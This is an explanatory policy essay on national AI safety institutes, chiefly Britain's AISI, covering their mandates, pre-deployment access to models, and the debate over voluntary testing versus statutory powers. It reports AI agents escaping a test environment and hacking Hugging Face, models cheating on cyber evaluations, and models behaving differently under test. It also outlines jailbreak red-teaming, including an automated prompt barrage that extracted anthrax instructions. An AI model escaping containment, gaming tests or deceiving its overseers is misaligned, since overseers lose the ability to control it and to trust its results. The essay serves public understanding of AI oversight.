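# National AI safety institutes: their legal mandate, access to models and independence

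## What national AI safety institutes are and what is disputed

National AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The United Kingdom set up the first one in November 2023, and at least nine other governments, counting the European Union, have since done something similar. Their staff look for abilities that could do serious damage, such as helping with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and for weak points in the safeguards that developers add to prevent misuse. Most institutes work by agreement with developers and have no power to demand a model or block its release. The EU's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission and so not strictly national, does have legal powers over developers.

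The British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes it as a Commerce Department unit that evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities.

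### Frontier models, evaluations and early access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose means that one system can write code, answer chemistry questions and draft a letter, so nobody can list all its uses in advance. Which models qualify as frontier changes every few months. The AI Security Institute compared leading closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. On cyber tasks, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Testers who find a dangerous cyber ability in a closed model may therefore have less than half a year before it also appears in an open-weight model, which no company can recall.

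An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Ilott and Leung, in *Our First Year*, an account of AISI's work up to late 2024 by its director and its chief technology officer, describe three kinds:

- Automated benchmarks put hundreds of questions to a model and give a quick reading of its abilities.
- Red-teaming puts specialists in a particular threat in front of the model, and they work through a scenario in depth.
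- Human uplift studies resemble randomised controlled trials. Researchers give people such as novices or computer science students the use of an AI model and measure whether they get better at a potentially harmful task.

AISI combines these methods because no single one is enough to determine how risky a model is. A model can score well on written questions about a pathogen but be of little practical use to a novice, and a benchmark alone would not show this. A model may also behave differently under test than in ordinary use, which AISI studies as a separate research question.

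Pre-deployment access is access to a model for testing before its developer releases it to customers. It matters because the developer can still repair a safeguard or hold the model back at that stage. Access also varies in depth. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Deeper access can include a version of the model without safeguards, records of its reasoning, internal documents or the weights.

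### One test, from access to report

A test begins when the developer gives the institute access to the model. In Britain and the United States, access depends on the developer's agreement, so the developer has a large say in when testing starts and what access the testers get. The testers then choose a threat and try to get the model to help with it.

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes one such session. Four AISI experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax as a weapon. The chatbot refused when they asked in various ways for a list of ingredients. They then ran a custom algorithm that sent it thousands of automated questions and prompts. Eventually it produced a detailed list of materials and equipment, with step-by-step instructions for making the mixture at home. The newspaper agreed to withhold the system's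 name. Almost any safeguard fails after enough attempts, so a result like this should be judged partly by the number of attempts, time and skill the attack took. The same team needed about six hours to obtain hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

Other tests measure models' abilities. In the spring of 2026, AISI had models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempt a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The attack would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours, but the models could finish it much faster.

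The institute then shares its findings with the developer. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told The New York Times that the companies try to fix the problem and report back. The formal process ends there, and AISI cannot compel a repair because it has no regulatory power. Ilott and Leung write that the tests are not "government safety certificates" and that AISI never endorses the safety of a particular model. AISI publishes some results but shares those containing sensitive material only with certain government agencies and companies. The whole cycle can be short. AISI released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it in April 2026. Anthropic had withheld the model from the public over cybersecurity fears, and AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to it.

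### Bletchley and the international network

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between the then prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of three leading developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak later told The New York Times that the pace of development "was surprising even to them". That November he announced the institute at a summit of world leaders on AI safety, which he hosted at Bletchley Park. The companies whose models AISI would test had thus helped persuade the government that it needed such a body.

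AISI worked with developers from the start, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and evaluated 16 models in its first year. The Biden administration took the same approach. Leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the new division of the Commerce Department, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

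The British and American institutes signed an agreement in April 2024 and later ran several joint tests. A month after the agreement, at a second summit in Seoul, 28 international partners agreed that frontier models should not have certain capabilities, including offensive chemical and biological capabilities and the potential to evade human oversight, without suitable safeguards. Sixteen companies committed there to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. By November 2024, shortly before its first meeting, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had ten members. Its task was to compare ways of measuring and reducing risk. China and India were not founding members, although The New York Times lists them among the countries with similar bodies.

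Governments also cooperate bilaterally. The AI Security Institute announced an agreement with Australia's institute in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany that June.

### The institutes compared

For most of its life, AISI sat in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that Andy Burnham scrapped that department within days of becoming prime minister in July 2026. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July, assigns AISI to the Cabinet Office. Two days later, the government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* instead named the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new unit that combines the prime minister's office with the core functions of the Cabinet Office. The two statements are compatible, and both place AISI at the centre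 of government. When AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on AISI's website on 30 November, the page's footer still carried the name of the abolished department.

| Body | Parent | Legal basis | Budget and staff | Powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | Cabinet Office, in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet | Government decision, no statute | £66 million a year; more than 100 technical staff | None |
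| US: CAISSI | National Institute of Standards and Technology, Commerce Department | Government decision; bill to put it into law passed a House committee in June 2026 | $10 million a year | None |
| EU: AI Office | European Commission | AI Act of 2024 | Commission budget and staff | Can demand information, evaluate models and seek fines, through the Commission |
| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | Federal industry department | Government decision | C$50 million over five years, announced in 2024 | None |
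| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision | Within the agency's resources | None |

The British figures come from the AI Security Institute, which also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Despite its funding, the institute has a recruitment problem. Pay below the senior leaders is capped at £145,000 a year, and many of the staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

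The American budget is harder to establish. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and the Associated Press gives the same figure for the yearly allocation, about an eighth of AISI's. *NIST Budget Update* (2026), by Gates and Szakal, two officials of the parent institute, starts from $11 million and sets out a request for $28 million in fiscal 2027. The think tank IFP gives an operating budget of $15 million. These figures may count different things, but by any of them the US centre has far less than AISI, although most of the leading developers are American.

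Congress has not agreed on the right amount. The bill in the table would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican representative Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million. He then withdrew it and conceded that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

### Researcher, adviser, regulator

Much of the argument about national AI safety institutes does not distinguish between three jobs. A researcher finds out what a model can do, an adviser tells ministers or a company how to interpret the findings, and a regulator sets or enforces rules that a company must obey.

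AISI describes itself as a research organisation, and most of its work fits that description, including Inspect, its free testing software, which other governments and some developers use. Ministers steer the research. In a 2025 letter about the renamed institute, the responsible UK minister reported having instructed it to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". AISI also has an advisory role. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Leung then became both vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce.

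The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is not a regulator. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government planned to extend AISI's advisory role to "binding regulatory functions". The government effectively said no. Its answer, which Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) reproduces, described the institute's research and added that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

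In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), compared the present with the 1830s, when Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories but the state could not enforce them until it created an inspectorate, which began with four people. AISI's situation is the reverse, because Britain has more than a hundred experts who can inspect a model but no law that requires developers to give them access.

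The US centre promotes American AI as well as doing research. Its five focus areas, which its parent, NIST (2026), listed in March, include supporting the adoption of AI across the American economy and shaping international conditions in favour of American AI. The others are tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. The list does not include regulating developers. Of the bodies in the table, only the EU AI Office is a regulator in the full sense.

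### Three disputes and four positions

The dispute over mandate is whether an institute should keep to research and advice or receive statutory powers, which are granted by law. Britain has hesitated over this for two years. In late 2024 Ilott and Leung welcomed the government's plan to put AISI on a statutory footing and called it critical to the institute's power and independence. In October 2026 AISI still had no statutory footing, and Narayan was promising to "legislate wherever necessary".

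Access is disputed both in principle and in fact. The AI Security Institute (AISI) claims "privileged access" to the way companies develop their models, while The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both may be right, since a company can explain its general approach without disclosing the details of a particular model. It is also uncertain whether companies will keep giving the institute their models. Some months after AISI got early access to Mythos, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

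An institute can be too close to the companies it tests or to the politicians it serves. AISI hires from the leading developers and depends on their goodwill. Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. In the United States the worry is more about politics. Two former officials said, in a story carried by ABC News, that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

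Four positions run through these disputes, and some people hold more than one of them:

- Supporters of voluntary cooperation think that developers will show more, and sooner, to a research partner than to a body that can punish them.
- Supporters of legal powers answer that a tester who depends on permission can lose access just when a model is most dangerous, so the law should secure access and perhaps allow the state to stop a release.
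- Those who want the White House and the security agencies to lead argue that testing belongs close to the people who hold secret intelligence about threats and can act on the results.
- Advocates of testers outside government would give the work to independent organisations, so that neither a minister nor a developer controls the findings.

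## The case for voluntary cooperation without legal powers

AISI restated its voluntary approach in October 2026. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out the practices AISI thinks developers most urgently need. In it, the institute added that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wants to work out good practice with the companies first, and formal technical standards could come later.

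In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, the minister, Narayan, gave the government's version of the case. It described working directly with developers to find weaknesses and fix them "before they are widely used", and building enough expertise inside government to understand AI systems as they evolve. Ministers, AISI and the developers mostly describe what cooperation has produced. They seldom argue directly against legal powers, so the argument below includes some steps that their case needs but that they have not spelled out.

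### Developers may show a partner more than an enforcer

The argument about disclosure runs like this:

1. Testers find more weaknesses, and find them sooner, when the developer shares things that an outsider cannot see.
2. The developer knows best what those things are, and a legal demand will only produce what the demand names.
3. A developer that shows a weakness to an enforcer supplies evidence for a fine or a blocked release.
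4. Developers will therefore show more to an institute that cannot punish them.

There is good evidence that inside knowledge helps testers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how AISI began in May 2025 to test the safeguards that stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of unreleased safeguards, versions of its models with certain guardrails removed, and its internal policy guidance on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI switched off some protections during the tests so that AISI could examine the others separately.

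Anthropic was similarly open. According to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the American and British testers received models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. They also received documents on safeguard design, a record of known vulnerabilities, and live scores from the classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations for harmful content. Anthropic writes that this helped the testers concentrate on the most promising areas "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". The relationship began with consultations and grew over about a year into continuing access at several stages of development. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls this depth of access necessary for the work.

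The companies benefit from cooperating because, as the AI Security Institute argued in 2024, a state-backed tester can use national security information that private testers lack. Both companies give this expertise as a reason for cooperating.

The argument's step about punishment is weak. Neither company writes that it would have refused a regulator the same material, and neither compares its experience with how it would treat a body that has legal powers. Both also had a commercial reason to cooperate, since they wanted to find the holes in their products before an attacker did, and they would still have that reason if the law changed. The record does show that a body with no powers can obtain a great deal from a willing developer, which was far from obvious in 2023.

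### What the agreements provide

The material that OpenAI and Anthropic handed over gives a fair idea of what a voluntary agreement can provide. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since signed further agreements. In December 2025 it announced a memorandum of understanding on research with Google DeepMind, which expanded an existing collaboration. A partnership with ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, followed in February 2026 and covers the security and social effects of voice systems. A broader agreement with Microsoft in May 2026 covers evaluations of high-risk capabilities, tests of safeguards, and research on how society can withstand the effects of AI.

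A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do and is usually not legally binding. A memorandum about research, like Google DeepMind's, also differs from a promise to hand over each new model before release. Research cooperation and pre-release access can support each other, because researchers who already work together know whom to contact when a model is ready for testing.

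### Agreements can change faster than statutes

One argument for voluntary cooperation is that the people who run the tests should be free to revise the arrangement themselves, so that tests keep pace with models. Testers have new dangers to look for as models improve. Two technical teams can change their plans at their next meeting, whereas a bill and any later amendment to it have to go through Parliament.

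OpenAI's account of its work with AISI supports the case for voluntary cooperation. Their staff met about once a week from May 2025 through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI tested a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI tested it again. OpenAI also built special configurations in response to AISI's findings. It concludes that continuing collaboration can yield more than a single evaluation before launch.

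The scope of voluntary cooperation can also grow without new legislation. OpenAI's work with the US centre began with what models could do in areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology, and later expanded to the security of AI agents, which act on a computer on the user's behalf. The AI Security Institute says that by July 2026 it was also stress-testing the internal monitors of frontier AI companies.

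Ministers make a broader version of the argument. In a December 2025 government factsheet, they favoured letting regulators respond flexibly to how people use AI in particular settings, over "rigid, one-size-fits-all rules". This makes sense for a hospital or a bank that buys an AI tool, since each already has a regulator. It helps less with an unreleased model, because nobody outside the company is using it yet and regulators have no setting to examine.

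The argument from speed has two problems. First, a developer can narrow or end an agreement as quickly as it can widen one. Second, a statute need not contain the details, because Parliament could grant a general power to examine models and let the institute decide how to use it.

### A statute written now may fix the wrong tests

If Parliament wrote specific tests or pass marks into law, developers would work towards them. The science of evaluation is young, so some of the tests would soon prove too easy or measure the wrong thing. Developers would still pass them, and the public would take the results as proof of safety. Supporters of voluntary cooperation conclude that the government should wait until the methods have settled before legislating for tests.

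AISI's own results are strong evidence that tests go out of date. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that models still struggled with realistic cyber exercises that required success at several stages in a row. In spring 2026, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations from beginning to end. Success on easier, apprentice-level cyber tasks had already risen from under 9 per cent in late 2023 to about 50 per cent two years later.

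The score also depends on how testers run the test. AISI raised one model's result on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points only by improving the model's instructions and the software tools around it. In the summer of 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that standard evaluations limit how much computing an AI agent may use, and that lifting the limit changed the agent's measured ability. That July it found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a law had fixed the 2025 procedure, with its computing limit, regulators could have underrated the models they tested.

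This is the best-supported argument for voluntary cooperation, but it supports a narrower conclusion than its defenders need. It counts against writing specific tests into a statute, but not against a law that requires a developer to hand over a model and lets AISI choose the tests and revise them at any time.

### Whether powers would drive away the researchers

On the voluntarist view, AISI's researchers accept its lower pay because they get to do interesting research on the newest models. Inspectors, by contrast, follow fixed procedures, keep records that will stand up in court, and may spend months in a dispute with a company's lawyers. If AISI became an inspectorate, some of its best people might leave, which would weaken its tests despite its stronger powers.

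Cavanaugh and Camilleri, in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government. Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants more law on AI, but in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) it attributes AISI's work so far to voluntary cooperation and access to talent.

These judgements show that people will join a research institute without powers, but whether they would leave one that had them is a guess. Ilott and Leung welcomed a statutory footing in 2024, so they evidently did not expect legislation itself to drive away their staff, although a statutory footing is less than a power to punish. The government could also have AISI do the tests and another body use the results to enforce the law.

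### What AISI says its work has changed

AISI tested more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares how well two leading systems, released six months apart, resisted universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that defeat a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. In tests concerning biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to find one for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long.

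OpenAI says AISI sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and that it responded by changing its products, fixing how it enforced its policies, and retraining some of its classifiers. According to OpenAI, AISI believes the safeguards became substantially stronger over those months. OpenAI adds that, towards the end, anyone trying to develop a universal attack would have set off so many warnings that the company would probably have noticed and banned them. It also says the US centre found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and that OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Anthropic says that after one of the government testers' discoveries, it redesigned the structure of its safeguards instead of patching the single flaw. NIST, the US centre's parent, also reports "concrete security improvements" at both companies.

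The cooperation has led to real repairs, which are a better guide to how much it has achieved than the 40-fold figure. In its press release, the UK government called that figure an improvement "between model generations", but AISI describes the pair only as two leading systems, and they may come from different companies. The 10-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, while the seven-hour one required the testers to invent something new. With only two systems, the ratio depends heavily on the chance that a public weakness worked on one of them. It also measures the effort an attack takes rather than the danger that results, since a model may comply with a harmful request but give an answer that is wrong or that a novice could not use.

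It is just as hard to say how much of the improvement is due to AISI. AISI attributes the progress to extra layers of protection that several companies added, and to greater efforts to find and repair universal jailbreaks, which would include its own efforts. OpenAI also had other testers, and counts more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns. Some of the flaws AISI found would have been much harder to discover without its special access, so fixing them may have done less to stop real attackers than one might expect from the number of reports. No developer has settled the question by building the same model without AISI's help.

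Other results in the report count against the voluntary approach. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Safeguards against biological misuse were among the strongest, and those against other kinds of misuse were often much easier to defeat. Basic, widely available attacks defeated some recent systems, while others withstood specialists for many hours. AISI found almost no correlation between how capable a model is and how strong its safeguards are (an R² of 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into them. An institute without legal powers can help a company that has already decided to spend the money, but has little to offer when a company has decided not to.

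### The directors' letter of November 2026

By the autumn of 2026 members of Parliament were asking whether voluntary cooperation was enough. In July, AI agents had escaped the limits of a test at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether the government still thought voluntary commitments sufficient or was considering new legal requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

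AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, then wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November. He read two passages from the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, and a committee member published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The directors write that AI companies are using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They say it is highly uncertain how far this will go and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. They also believe, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability "to oversee and control them".

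Both passages are warnings. The requests that day came from Burnham. In *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), a statement by the Prime Minister's Office, the government asked AI companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation of their models. AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also wants developers to report incidents quickly, and wants independent experts to check how developers manage risks. Burnham told the committee that those experts might work inside the companies, and called the proposals the start of a conversation.

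The government responded to a grave warning from its own experts with another offer of cooperation. The warning makes waiting riskier, although it does not refute the voluntary approach. AISI plans to develop good practice first and standards afterwards, which assumes there is time for both, but its directors are no longer sure that oversight will keep up.

### Cavanaugh and Camilleri's alternative

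Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing twelve days before the letter, accept that AISI can no longer count on seeing models early, and that only legislation would change this. AISI lost early access for 17 days in September 2026, after the White House asked developers to hold back new models until US agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to become valuable in ways that depend less on early access, and they do not call for a law.

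AISI could support Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that check AI systems for customers. The government has estimated that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. With steady government funding, AISI's Inspect software could become the industry's standard tool. AISI could also help set requirements for firms that check AI used in critical national infrastructure, and the national accreditation service could certify the firms that meet them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri concede that such a role goes beyond AISI's remit and would require a political decision.

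They also want AISI to do more research on neglected international problems, such as AI verification and ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. AISI could pursue one or more of these with ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research. They think AISI could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither the United States nor China. They warn against spreading its technical staff too thinly, and do not want it to become a research funder or lead the introduction of AI into public services.

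These are sensible things for AISI to do, but defending voluntary cooperation with them concedes the main point, because an institute that needs a plan for losing access does not have secure access. A minister also cannot learn what an unreleased model can do from testing software, certified firms or research on verification. Defenders of the voluntary approach might answer that developers will keep coming to an institute whose skills they need, and OpenAI and Anthropic do praise AISI's skills. But the White House made the September request to hold models back, and developers would have received it however useful they found AISI.

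## The case for legal powers, and who should hold them

No British law entitles AISI to see a model, so nobody broke the law when the institute lost early access to new models for 17 days in September 2026. Supporters of legal powers object to this arrangement because a public safety check is meant to protect people who have no say in what a developer does. They argue that if the developer can refuse the check, delay it or ignore the result, those people are relying on the developer's own judgement.

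Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that AISI is an adviser without the power to act on a serious risk, and that some people are wrong to think it already provides the protection a regulator would. AISI would still lack that power even if every developer handed over every model on time. Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents.

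Developers' past cooperation is weaker evidence for a voluntary system than it looks. A developer has little reason to refuse a test it expects to pass, but more reason to refuse, or to hand the model over two days before launch, when it suspects a fault or when a rival is about to release something better. A voluntary system could therefore work well for years and then fail in the first serious case, and its earlier record would give little warning.

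A law would also make it easier for a well-meaning developer to be cautious. A company that delays a launch by a month to repair a safeguard gives its competitors a month's advantage, unless they have to do the same. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that some people in the AI companies had said "intervention is needed", according to Byrne's published transcript. Burnham did not say what kind of intervention they meant, so this is only modest evidence that developers would accept a binding rule.

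### Four kinds of legal power

People use "legal powers" for several things that do not have to come together:

- Under a duty to notify, a developer must tell the state that it is building a certain kind of model, or that something has gone wrong with one.
- Under a duty to give access, it must let the state's testers examine the model.
- Under a duty to answer findings, it must respond to what the testers report.
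- With a power to stop, the state can delay a model's release, restrict its use or order its withdrawal.

Parliament could put AISI on a statutory footing, with its existence and budget written into law, without giving it any power over developers.

Notification demands the least of a company, but it can still have large effects. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require developers to report certain incidents to the federal government within 72 hours. These incidents include a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls, and any loss of control of a model, even if nobody suffers harm. In *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentator who is not a lawyer reads this as covering every model that breaks out of its test environment. No networked environment is perfectly secure, so a developer could not avoid reports just by patching each hole, and might have to build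 models that do not try to escape. But a company that must report every escape it notices has a reason to look less closely, so a reporting duty works better if somebody outside the company can check the records.

Provisions on access need careful drafting. A law that only required developers to "provide the model" would let them wait until just before release and hand over the finished product. A duty that began at public release would not have covered the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because they escaped from a test inside the company.

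Public debate rarely covers the duty to answer findings, although it would impose little burden. The law could require companies to reply in writing to AISI's findings within a fixed time, saying what they have changed or why they disagree. Coroners in England and Wales already have a similar power. They can send an organisation a report about a risk of future deaths, and it must reply within 56 days, but the coroner cannot tell it what to do. A duty like this would leave the decision with the company but make it harder to ignore a warning quietly.

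A legal power to stop an AI model can apply before training, before release or after release. The AI Kill Switch bill, which two members of the US House introduced after the OpenAI incident, mainly covers shutting down models that are already running. ControlAI, a British campaign group, wants the state to license developers before they train a large model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants the American government to be able to block risky training. Shutting down a model after release works only while the developer still controls it, so the state could stop an open-weight model only before its release.

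| Proposal | Main duties and powers | Who would use them |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's planned bill, UK, 2024–25 | Access for testing | AISI |
| ControlAI's brief, UK | Licences before training, banned capabilities, shutdown orders | AISI, turned into a regulator |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, UK | Access, incident reports, evidence of safety before release, power to halt deployment | A separate regulator, with AISI as technical adviser |
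| FRONTIER Act, US | Incident reports within 72 hours | Federal government |
| AI Kill Switch bill, US | Orders to slow or shut down a model | Homeland Security secretary |
| Amodei's plan, US | Risk assessments, outside testing, power to block training | Federal government |

### ControlAI's plan to make AISI the regulator

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* sets out the most detailed plan for giving the powers to the institute itself. Under this plan, AISI would become an independent regulator and issue three kinds of licence.

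1. A training licence would cover any model that takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. The applicant would have to submit plans for reducing risk, including a way to shut the system down.
2. A compute licence would cover cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second. They would have to keep track of their hardware and know who their customers are.
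3. An application licence would cover companies that build on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic if they did not make the model significantly more capable.

The two thresholds are far apart. A data centre running at 10^17 operations per second would need a little over three years to perform 10^25 operations. Roughly a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips reach that speed at the precision developers commonly use for training. The compute licence would therefore apply to many sites that could not train a frontier model in any reasonable time. This makes some sense, since a developer could spread a training run over several sites, but AISI would have to oversee many data centres with staff it hired to test models.

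ControlAI also wants to prohibit AI systems of any size from surpassing human intelligence in general tasks, escaping their designated environments, or improving or developing other AI systems. Developers would need a robust argument that a system's dangerous capabilities were under control before they could build it. AI companies already use AI to improve AI, as AISI's directors told Burnham, so a regulator that enforced that ban would be ordering the leading developers to stop work already under way.

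One can reject those prohibitions and still think AISI should hold the powers. It already has specialists, testing software and working relationships with developers, which a new body would take years to acquire. The people who best understand a test result would also be close to the decision about how to act on it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies AI's effects on society, argued in 2024 for giving the powers to AISI itself. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* also calls for AISI to have a statutory footing and the regulatory powers needed to deal with the most advanced systems.

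Even under ControlAI's plan, a new AI Security Board, rather than the testers, would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of a model. A separate group of scientists would advise the board. The plan therefore partly separates finding a danger from acting on it, although both would happen within one organisation.

### The Commons committee's plan for a separate regulator

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its plan on 18 November 2026. The committee has eleven members from the Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat parties, and its recommendations do not bind the government. Under the plan, AISI would remain the technical adviser and a separate regulator would hold the powers. The committee lists ten gaps in British law, three of which closely match the powers in dispute.

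The committee complains that nobody in Britain has a statutory power to obtain a model. It treats the lack of controls on training, containment and use inside the company as a separate gap. The distinction is sensible, because a law could entitle AISI to examine a model shortly before release and still leave the developer free to use it internally for months beforehand.

Independent verification checks a developer's claims, such as that its safeguards work, that its test environment is secure, or that staff will notice misuse. Access to the model helps to check the safeguards but reveals little about the company's security or its staff, so someone has to examine the company as well. The committee also wants evidence of safety before release, which the developer would have to supply. A lack of good evidence would then itself be a reason to delay release, whereas under voluntary testing AISI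 has to find a fault before anyone has grounds to worry.

The power to stop deployment matters most when the institute and the company disagree. Suppose AISI concludes that a novice could get dangerous help from a model, but the developer concludes that the remaining risk is small. Under current arrangements the developer's view prevails, because it decides whether to release the model. The committee wants a public authority to be able to restrict or halt deployment. It also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.

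Such a power needs a standard, or the regulator would have to invent one during each dispute. This is why the committee's list begins with the lack of definitions of acceptable harm. Agreeing on these definitions will be hard. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, describes continuing disagreement over what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. More tests would help estimate how likely the risks are, but they cannot settle how much risk the public should bear in return for a model's benefits.

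The committee's best reason for separating the two jobs is its view that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, should decide what risk is acceptable, and that researchers should inform those decisions. A scientist at AISI can estimate how much a model helps someone who wants to make a weapon. Whether to accept that risk in exchange for better medical research is a political choice, and voters should be able to remove the people who make it.

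The committee also proposes a general legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm. British workplace safety law has relied on such duties since 1974. A general duty suits a changing technology better than a list of tests would, because companies must address new dangers even if Parliament has not named them. The drawback is that a developer may not learn exactly what the duty requires until a regulator or a court decides a case.

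Another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, reached a similar conclusion. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) examined harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and looked at testing by regulators before AI systems reach the market. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the committee wants a new oversight body with real powers over the whole AI supply chain, which would include many ordinary businesses as well as a few frontier developers. A body with such a wide remit might spend most of its time on hiring software and facial recognition, leaving little for frontier models.

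### Whether separation would keep developers open

Supporters of keeping AISI separate from the regulator hope that developers would continue to show AISI their weak points, because a different body would impose penalties. This works only if the law limits what AISI passes on to the regulator. If AISI passes on everything it learns, a sensible company will treat it as part of the regulator. But the regulator would lose the best evidence it could have if AISI shared nothing.

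In British aviation, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch establishes why an accident happened without assigning blame, while the Civil Aviation Authority regulates airlines. The law gives special protection to what witnesses tell investigators, but the investigators publish their conclusions. As a similar compromise, AISI could report that a safeguard fails without handing over every internal document that helped it find the fault. However, crash investigators usually arrive after the event, while AISI would often be reporting on a product that the company hopes to launch soon, so the company would have more to lose from candour.

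Separating the regulator from AISI also takes more staff and time. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warns that many existing regulators lack the resources, powers and technical expertise to oversee AI. A new regulator would have to recruit from the small group of people AISI already struggles to hire at public-sector pay. If its staff could not follow AISI's reasoning, they would have to accept the findings on trust or repeat the work, delaying the model's release.

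The choice is easier if the powers are considered separately. AISI does the testing, so it makes sense for it to hold the right of access and to receive a developer's reply to its findings. An order to stop a model affects customers, competitors and perhaps relations with another country, so a regulator or minister who answers to Parliament is better placed to make it. This arrangement would still put some strain on AISI's relationships with developers, but less than ControlAI's plan, in which the same organisation would test a company's model, license the company and order shutdowns.

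### How the British bill lapsed

Britain came close to legislating for access. Peter Kyle, who became Labour's technology secretary in July 2024, had promised to replace the voluntary codes with a law. PoliticsHome quotes him as saying that Labour would "require the Frontier AI labs to release their safety data". The new government prepared a short bill aimed at the most powerful models. The Guardian's *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more 'comprehensive' bill* (2025) reports that the bill would have required companies to hand over their models for AISI to test.

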